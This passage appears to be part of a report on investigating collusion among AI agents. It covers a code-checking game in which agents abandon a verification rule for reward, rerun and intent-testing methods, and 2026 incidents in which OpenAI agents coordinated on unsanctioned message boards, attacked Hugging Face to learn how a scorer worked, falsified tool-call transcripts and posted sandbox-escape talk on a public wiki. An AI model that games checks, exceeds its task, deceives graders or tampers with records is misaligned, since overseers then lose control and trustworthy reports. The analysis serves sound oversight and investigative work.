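1. Each agent does its own task, such as analysing code, extracting records or searching a database. The system logs every tool call.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters in each message.
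3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows acceptance only on the basis of the complete log.
4. Each agent learns its reward and whether its verdict was right. It then writes a private reflection, which it can read in later episodes.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, analysed why agents break the rule. The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule always requires a rejection. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the actual quality of the work, and the work is correct in 87% of cases. The expected points from a verdict are therefore

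- accept: 0.87 × 10 = 8.7
- reject: 0.13 × 10 = 1.3.

An agent that follows the rule usually receives feedback that it was wrong. The instructions put the rule above the points, since agents must maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Agents still broke the rule. Across ten models, 93.6% of the ten-episode trajectories included unverified mutual acceptance, in which both agents accepted without the log.

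A trajectory counts towards that figure even if this happened only once. Luo and colleagues also calculated the share of episodes in which it happened, using ten of the 50 task sequences. That share ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It never happened in the first episode, so the agents evidently knew the rule and stopped following it later.

By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written in its private reflections, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." Among 100 agents running Qwen3.6, 98 relaxed the rule in a reflection before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after such a reflection and 11.4% of the time after any other. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. These are correlations, and the feedback could have caused both the reflection and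 the switch.

A fine for accepting faulty work would not easily fix the incentive. Luo and colleagues considered a scheme in which a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting pays better than rejecting whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

Agents that are better at their jobs gain more by not checking each other. The fine must exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 to make rejection worthwhile, and 36 at p = 0.95.

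### Which changes ended the habit

Cahyono used reruns to find out what keeps this behaviour going once it has started. Cahyono saved each pair's history after the second episode in which both agents accepted without the log, then resumed that same history under different conditions, so that each pair served as its own comparison. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes, usually five per run, in which both agents accepted.

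| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points per violation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
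| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, all memory erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward was necessary to start the behaviour, since pairs that had never received one always followed the rule, but it wasn't necessary to continue it. Most pairs kept accepting even under the unexplained penalty. If the work was correct about 87% of the time, accepting would then lose 1.3 points on average and rejecting would gain 1.3.

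Memory explains much of this persistence. Erasing all of it restored the rule in every pair, but erasing part of it often did not. Deleting only the private reflections made little difference, so the reflections may help agents abandon the rule but not be needed afterwards. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last two episodes immediately stopped accepting together. Agents that could remember their last five stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

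Cahyono cut the histories off before the first mutual acceptance, when they were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they were not just repeating themselves.

Finally, Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs would fit, and planted faulty work to see whether agents would still accept it. Agents with the old habit accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents whose memory had been wiped. This is useful for companies because they can make such a repair without catching anyone first. The result is weaker evidence that the agents respected the rule again, since an agent that only aimed to give correct verdicts would also reject faulty work once it could read the log.

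The experiment included only pairs that had formed the habit within ten episodes, so it may overstate how persistent the habit is. The habit's persistence also varied with the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced mutual acceptance to 1 of 25 episodes.

### Collusion or parallel adaptation

Both agents broke a rule and both gained, but they may have done so separately. Accepting earns an agent 8.7 points and rejecting earns it 1.3, whatever its partner decides, so unlike a firm in a cartel, it doesn't depend on its partner's restraint. Two agents with no interest in each other would still learn the same behavior, with the shared feedback as the common cause.

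Replacing one agent helps test whether the two had an arrangement. If they did, each should stop accepting when the other stops. After Cahyono ended the reward and replaced one agent, the newcomer never accepted. The remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents had accepted more often beside their old partners (88% and 100%), so the partner's conduct mattered somewhat, but the behaviour continued without reciprocation.

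GPT-6-Luna agents also showed little loyalty to their partners. In one test, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log. A false "yes" would have saved the partner from losing 10 points, but agents with the habit never gave one in 60 answers. When the partner had admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted the work in only 2 of 27 cases.

Five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the 15 DeepSeek pairs began with an explicit agreement, such as a proposal to "accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Those pairs colluded in this report's sense, because they coordinated on something their instructions forbade. The GPT-6-Luna pairs never made such an agreement, so parallel adaptation better explains their behavior. Cahyono thinks the habit began as a reasonable response to an impossible rule, and that the real problem is that it persisted.

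The retraining experiment in *PROVE* supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with rewards that depended on the evidence behind a verdict. An agent that had received the full log gained 1 for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it lost 1 for accepting and got 0 for rejecting, even if the work turned out to be correct. The agents were also rewarded for doing their own tasks well. After 192 six-episode games, mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes on ten new task sequences, while task success hardly changed (87.0% before, 86.5% after). When the full log did arrive, the agents accepted about as often as before, so they hadn't just learned to reject everything.

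Luo and colleagues then paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69.0%, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained, and that difference could be due to chance. If the untrained agent had been accepting as part of a bargain, it would be expected to do so much less often with a partner that rarely returned the favour.

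### Testing what an agent was aiming at

Blocking an outcome shows whether an agent looks for another way to reach it. Philosophers and computer scientists have also proposed guaranteeing the outcome to see whether the agent still acts.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed this into a definition for AI systems. An agent that took action a intended to cause outcome o if some alternative a′ would have been at least as good for it, had a′ also been certain to produce o:

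expected value of a ≤ expected value of a′ with o guaranteed.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Say the payout is worth 10 to Bob and setting the fire is worth -2, so burning down the garage is worth 8 in total and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and Bob wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and Bob would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

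An investigator can't look up what each outcome is worth to an AI model, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes the agent act differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice for its goals, however its environment changes, and only changes its behaviour when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions only roughly.

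The behavioural test can reveal an aim that the original record does not show. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. The agent reliably ran right and got it. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Similarly, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It no longer gave hints when the user had already said the word, but it still gave them when the user had said "apple".

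To apply this to the leak, an analyst could put a copy of the customer records at the outside address beforehand and let the agents see it. If A was preparing test data for a developer, it should still copy the records. If A was trying to get them out of the company, it would have no reason to copy them. The test wouldn't distinguish a joint plan from a migration, whose purpose is also to get the records to that address.

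It can go wrong in several ways:

- An agent may have more than one reason to act. If C sends the archive both to complete its standing job and to leak the records, guaranteeing the leak won't stop it. The full definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would together remove the agent's reason to act, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every set is infeasible.
- The change may give the agent new information. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made it recognise what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A control that named the explosive without claiming any knowledge of it would help separate these effects.
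- A benefit to the agent doesn't establish an aim. Ward and colleagues criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition on this point, using an algorithm that earns the most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the algorithm can count as intending that outcome even though it has no influence over whether anyone falls asleep.

### Tracing a failure to one step

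Counterfactual reruns can also help find which step in a long trace caused the harm. Engineers call this failure attribution, and usually define the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Most tools use a language model to find this step from the log, without rerunning the sequence.

The standard benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs in which people labelled the agent and step at fault. The language-model judges in the original 2025 study found the right step at most about 14% of the time. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *DeFA* by first mapping which steps used information from which others. Their best version found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. Accuracy is still low on long logs. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 found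 the right step in 19.0% of the benchmark's hand-crafted runs, which average about 52 steps, and that always choosing the longest step did equally well.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its answers by experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time and the right agent in 85.4% of the cases that could be scored for it. But the benchmark seems much easier than the original. A simple judge that used the same model and read the whole log once found the step in 69.7% of these cases, compared with only 17.9% of the original ones. Each failure also has a single planted cause, and an investigator can't assume that about a real incident.

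In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people often can't identify a single cause either. They reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In five of those, two agents shared the blame, as when one gave an impossible instruction and the other responded by clicking on something unrelated.

*DoVer* therefore treats a judge's answer as a hypothesis and tests it. The system edits the suspected instruction or plan, resumes the run from that point, and repeats this three times. Its edits rescued 18 to 28% of failed attempts at general research tasks and 49% of those at maths problems. Some of these rescues may have been luck, since a failed run can succeed when it is run again unchanged. An investigator should therefore also rerun without the edit. On the two harder sets of tasks, 58 to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't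 carried out the edited instruction. If an analyst tells B not to open the folder and the leak still happens, the analyst should first check whether B obeyed.

Restarting from an early step also gives every later step another chance to go differently, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by looking for the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome. Suppose that the records leak in 20% of runs restarted just before A copies them, 25% of those restarted just before B widens access, and 98% of those restarted just before C sends the archive. The leak was still unlikely just before B acted, but almost certain by the time C was about to send the archive. The analyst should then concentrate on what B had read before it widened access. These reruns don't show which agent first thought of leaking the records.

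Sometimes two steps cause harm only together. Suppose the leak requires both A's copying and B's permission change, and each happens in 30% of reruns, independently of the other. If the analyst fixes neither step, the records leak in 9% of runs. Fixing one as it originally happened raises this to 30%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. A's step therefore adds 21 points if the analyst fixes it first and 70 points if B's is already fixed. Shah averages over the possible orders, a method called the Shapley value:

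(21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points for each agent.

The two shares add up to the full 91-point increase. Equal shares mean the steps contributed equally, but the shares would be the same whether the steps were part of an accident, a migration or a joint plan.

The test has the opposite problem when another agent would have done the same thing. If a second maintenance agent would have opened the folder had B not done so, removing B doesn't change the outcome, even though B's action let C read the records. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of cause that handles this by holding the backup fixed, so that it still doesn't act when B is removed. In their example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. If neither had thrown, the bottle would not have broken, so Suzy's throw was a cause.

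Blame can disappear in a similar way when a group is responsible. Each fisherman in an overfished area can truthfully say that fishing less on his own would not have saved the stock. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) therefore assesses what the group could have avoided by coordinating, then divides the blame among its members. An analyst who changes only one agent at a time can miss harm that the agents could have prevented together.

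### When a rerun misleads

Randomness is the easiest problem to deal with, because more runs reduce it. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even when the analyst sets them to always choose the most probable next word, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests for processing. Testing many changes also creates more chances for a false alarm, just as repeated monitoring does.

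More runs don't help if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and checked that the restored copies were identical. The copies always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the random number generator's position in its sequence, so the copies had different tool failures from the original. Saving that position removed every difference.

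The task's success or failure was the same in every case, so an analyst who checked only the final result would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and nobody has measured how much such differences affect real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend always comparing an unchanged rerun with the original. They found no earlier replay method that reports how closely its reruns match the original.

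After a real leak, investigators have only one original run to compare with the reruns. If 30 of 40 unchanged reruns leak, the restored system can at least reproduce the incident. If only 1 of 40 leaks, the original may have been a rare accident, or the restored system may lack something that mattered, such as a message that was never logged. Even good message logs may not be enough to restore a run. Ma and colleagues had to generate new runs because they could not restart the failed ones other researchers had published, whose logs contained only the agents' messages.

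Changing an agent's memory can also create a situation that could never have occurred. If the analyst deletes B's record of widening access but leaves the folder open, B faces a permission that nobody seems to have granted. Any strange behaviour that follows may be a response to this contradiction. It is safer to restart from before B acted, or to change the folder and the memory together.

Agents may also recognise the rerun as a test and behave better than they did originally. An outside address that accepts anything, or a clock showing last month's date, could reveal the test. Unchanged reruns help detect this problem, because agents that still leak the records in 30 of 40 runs are evidently not holding back. But agents that suddenly can't send messages might become suspicious and act more cautiously, and the leaks could fall to 6 of 40 for that reason alone. To check, the analyst can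 block a channel that played no part in the sequence. If the leaks fall just as far, the disruption explains the drop, and the content of the messages may have had nothing to do with it.

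## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

Researchers who stage collusion know which agents were told to collude and can rerun the experiment. Investigators of a real incident usually have neither advantage. The best-documented real case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read those agents' reasoning. In September, independent researchers described another group of agents, apparently also OpenAI's, that had posted thousands of messages on an obscure wiki. These researchers had little more than the posts to work from.

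### From a hacking test to an attack

ExploitGym is a test of hacking ability in which each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, which one agent had set up inside a shared service that supplied software. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI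 did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need Hugging Face to get their flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag in an unintended way. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

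OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion requires the colluders to gain more than they otherwise would, so it may not cover this attack.

### Evidence that the agents coordinated

Copies of one model with similar tasks often act alike without influencing one another. To find out whether these agents had influenced one another, the investigators needed to know which agents had read which messages. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, reasoning and what they had read. An AI analyst took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It found the action for 93 and the probable agent for another six. The investigators could then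 trace messages from writer to reader and see what the readers did next.

In one case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent cited the veto in its reasoning and dropped the plan. OpenAI describes a second case, in which an agent paused because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Without a rerun, we can't be sure that it would have stayed paused without the message, but a shared trigger wouldn't explain why its reasoning changed in response to the message.

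The agents also had something like managers. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The agents also may not have carried out the work they received.

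Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share quickly rose above 90% after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced it and posted the result. A message set off the increase, which is evidence that agents influenced one another, but many may have used the discovery for their own purposes. An AI analyst classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these tags in detail.

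Some agents took risks that would make little sense if they cared only about their own scores. Several left scripts to report on the scorer after the agents themselves had submitted their work and stopped running. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic, since it would never see the result. Another agent volunteered for an experiment that could crash its own environment and announced its plan. Its transcript ends soon after the experiment, and it never returned. This behavior differs from the incentive-driven drift in the code-checking game, where each agent benefited from breaking the rule regardless of what its partner did.

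But the sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to fail them anyway. An agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its "own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that invented the reporting scripts removed its own script minutes before submitting, because the script might have spoiled its result.

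There is also good evidence that agents knew they lacked permission. Under their instructions, they could use only the specified weakness and would fail if they used any other approach. The investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts, where they often found agents writing that their actions were unintended and saw none conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few agents refused to take part. When the investigators searched all the transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

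Messages that acknowledge a limit distinguish collusion from authorised teamwork better than messages that set out a plan. The investigators had both here, along with evidence that agents changed their actions in response to messages. Agents that accepted assignments in the attack while recognising that it was out of scope colluded in this report's sense. The evidence doesn't establish this for each of the 700 agents, some of which may have taken part only briefly.

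### Impossible tasks, training and the lack of a human director

Some of the agents' similar behaviour did have a common cause. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited with the intended weakness. OpenAI's technical report adds that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

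(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Impossible tasks therefore largely explain why so many agents separately started looking for ways to cheat, but not why agents gave one another passwords, divided up the work or waited for permission to proceed.

Training probably made cooperation more likely too. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this behaviour spread to situations where the tool was missing. In earlier training runs, agents left notes in shared systems, other agents found them, and training reinforced the habit. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that such training could explain why agents treated messages from strangers as instructions.

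This matters for deciding how to fix the models, but it doesn't make the cooperation accidental. A person who learned teamwork at school can still choose to join a conspiracy. It does make obedience weaker evidence of a shared aim, because an agent that follows almost any instruction from another agent may do so without having the result as a goal.

OpenAI also closed the channel once by accident. In early July, heavy use by agents knocked out the shared service, and the earlier message board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt it. Agents created new boards within about a day of the tests resuming. These agents were from new runs, and the one that founded the main July board worked out the method for itself, so they were probably not trying to get around the closure. More likely, the research model had learned a general tendency to look for other agents while training in the period when the earlier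 board existed.

OpenAI says no human directed the agents' actions, and the other evidence supports this. Nearly all the agents started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, and investigators could trace the main board and the plans on it to agents. This differs from the case of the employee who split a theft into three requests. Some OpenAI staff did know that agents were communicating. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and on 27 June responders linked unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents and an improvised board. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required. Staff failed to intervene, but there is no sign that anyone approved the communication or that the agents thought anyone had.

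### How a mailbox convention spread

The board had one long list of messages, which soon became hard to use, so some agents created mailboxes, separate folders where others could leave messages for them. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed how this convention began, and their account is a good example of how to tell whether agents copied a practice from each other or invented it independently.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Evidence about its origin | Likely explanation |
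|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 21:13 | AIC71C announces a mailbox, which nobody uses | The announcement mentions that the main list has become very large | Invention |
| About 5 hours later | 23619E creates an inbox and tells others how to use it | Its reasoning mentions the crowded list and describes the inbox as a new convention | Second invention |
| About 8 hours after that | Another agent creates an inbox | It had just inspected a different agent's inbox, and its reasoning mentions copying the convention | Copying |

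The first two agents had the same problem and found the same obvious solution, which suggests they found it independently, but 23619E could have read AIC71C's public announcement of its mailbox. If 23619E had copied the idea, though, we would expect it to mention the earlier mailbox in its reasoning instead of proposing something new. An analyst could check by searching everything 23619E had read for the announcement.

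The last case is much clearer. The agent opened an existing inbox, wrote that it would use the convention, and then created its own. This order holds even if the clocks were wrong, since an agent can't inspect an inbox that doesn't exist yet. There was also a case of direct teaching between the second and third rows. 23619E had asked others to leave messages in its inbox, and agent 23619B eventually did so and later created its own.

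Agents can be wrong about whether they influenced each other. The agent that founded the main board later reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when in fact its own messages had inspired the others. An analyst who relied on that statement would have wrongly concluded that the agents discovered messaging independently.

Arbitrary details are usually better evidence of copying than useful ones. Any agent facing a crowded list might think of a mailbox, but two agents are unlikely to invent the same meaningless name independently. However, a detail that looks arbitrary may be useful. For example, agents began their messages with "zz", which put them at the top of the list because the tool sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order.

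### Transcripts that agents had altered

Some agents had tampered with the investigators' evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. These transcripts showed one command when the system had run another, or showed output that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

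The agents aimed to fool a scorer they imagined, and the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving humans. But that purpose doesn't make the transcripts more accurate. If a transcript shows that B opened a folder, but B could falsify its tool calls, B may have done something else.

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and easy to recognise. They argue that if agents had managed to falsify their records undetectably, there would probably also have been attempts of intermediate quality, and they saw none. This is reasonable, but finding no subtle falsification is still weak evidence that there was none. If ten transcripts contained subtle changes and the investigators had a 5% chance of noticing each, they would find nothing about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Their search also missed at least one falsification they knew about from other evidence, so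 7% is a minimum.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors receive a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report establishes whether they do.

An analyst can check altered transcripts against effects outside the agent's control. When one agent tested a falsification, its transcript showed a command that should have created a file, but no file appeared. Records from Hugging Face's servers could also confirm that an agent had logged in or taken data. The agents' reasoning is useful too, because it often described the falsification openly, and the investigators found no evidence that the agents had tried to manipulate it to fool the scorer.

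The message board was probably more reliable than the altered transcripts, but it was not tamper-proof. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages and never saw one succeed. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained much greater control of its systems. The names on messages could also be wrong. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them posted 429 signed messages by the end of the day. The signing is further evidence of organised cooperation and a reason to trace messages to transcripts instead of trusting the names on them.

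### Who was in the sample, and who read it

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board. This was a good way to find participants, but it means the percentages describe agents that used the board, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. If 3% of the agents that never found the board had also tried to attack Hugging Face, the board would still look like the main influence, but if 50% had, the impossible tasks would explain much more. The investigators had no comparison group to tell them which was the case.

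The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tended to be close together, which made the test easier than the real task. In stretches with few known times, the error could be hours, so a reaction could appear to come before its cause.

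Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

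The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the message board.

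GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of an analyst lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one. Copies of a model also tend to share mistakes, so an analyst running on another company's model would probably have been a better check.

This affects some findings more than others. A human can read both agents' transcripts to check a claim that one agent wrote a message and the other acted on it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is harder to check, because it depends on whether the analysts recognised deception wherever it occurred.

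### Criticism of the investigation

OpenAI had considerable control over the outside investigation. It agreed to seven questions and set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It had also restricted access to the research model, so the investigators couldn't rerun the agents with the message board closed or the impossible tasks removed.

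The investigators' findings depended on their access to transcripts. For their first two visits, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. They found three, and OpenAI later found six. The investigators received a much larger set only on their third visit, when they discovered the falsified tool calls, one of their most important findings. They would have missed this if the work had ended after the two days originally planned.

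Critics argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, can redact the results and decides whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they say OpenAI shared more data when they asked for it.

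Despite this criticism, OpenAI's control over the outside report is unlikely to have made the coordination look greater than it was. OpenAI had an interest in playing down the incident, yet its own report also describes agents that divided up work and attacked another company. The origins of the behaviour are less certain, because OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and the explanation that the agents learned to collaborate in training comes mostly from the company.

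### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

On 4 September, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The board was on DseWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone could edit. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents then posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. They shared test answers and discussed ways around restrictions on their internet access.

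Reported counts vary. TechSpot reports that the researchers' published dataset contains 14,666 edits under 3,103 names, made between 11 May and 2 July. The agents chose their own names, and one agent could use several, so the number of names is not a count of agents.

The researchers could read only what the agents had posted, which leaves much less to work with than in the Hugging Face case.

| Evidence | Hugging Face incident | Wiki incident |
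|---|---|---|
| Messages | A copy of the main board | Public posts |
| What agents read before acting | In the transcripts, with gaps | Not in the posts |
| Reasoning | In about 1,300 transcripts | None |
| Original instructions | ExploitGym tasks | Inferred from the posts |
| Who ran the agents | Confirmed by OpenAI | Inferred by outside researchers |

The posts are enough to show that agents used the wiki as a channel. People had almost abandoned the site, so its ordinary users are very unlikely to have made thousands of edits about tests and restrictions. Requests and replies on the same pages would also be good evidence that some agents read what others had written.

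It is less certain who ran the agents. They identified themselves as OpenAI's, and ICT Business reports that about 98.5% of their edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI often uses, but so do many other companies. Suppose OpenAI's agents would nearly always post from Azure, and another operator's agents would do so a quarter of the time. Edits from Azure would then be about four times as likely if the agents were OpenAI's. The thousands of edits don't strengthen this evidence much, because one operator's agents would tend to use the same service every time.

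The timing also fits OpenAI. The company dates the first message on an improvised board in its own systems to 12 May, a day after the first edit in the wiki dataset. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tended to create such boards since at least May. But Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents, so the boards alone can't identify OpenAI. The evidence as a whole makes OpenAI the most likely source.

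When the report came out, an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned of them, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had not had a chance to review the findings before publication. Declining to comment is weak evidence either way, since companies often do so while they are still investigating. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering questions from the European Union.

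It is much harder to tell from the posts how far the agents influenced one another. If two agents give the same answer to a test question, even a wrong one, the second may have copied the first or reached the answer independently. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator could check whether the second agent had opened the first one's message, but a public post doesn't show which agents read it. Agents that found the wiki and decided not to use it don't appear in the posts either, so nobody can calculate what share of the agents that found it joined in.

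The agents' aims are uncertain for the same reason. A post that explains how to get around a restriction is good evidence that its writer knew about the restriction, but it doesn't show whether the writer's instructions allowed the attempt, as they might in a security test. The newsletter Import AI (2026) warns that agents with their own means of communication could more easily develop misaligned goals together. The wiki is evidence that agents found such a means, but they could have shared test answers without developing a new goal, since each agent may just have wanted to pass its own test.

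Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had found more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data without authorisation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding new ones. These discoveries make it less likely that the wiki was an isolated accident. But if volunteers search for posts that resemble those on the wiki, the sites they find will look alike partly because of how they searched.

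The company that ran the agents could answer most of these questions by searching its transcripts for a few distinctive posts from the wiki. A match would identify the company and the agent that wrote the post. The surrounding transcript would contain the agent's instructions and what it read before posting.

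## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to conclude

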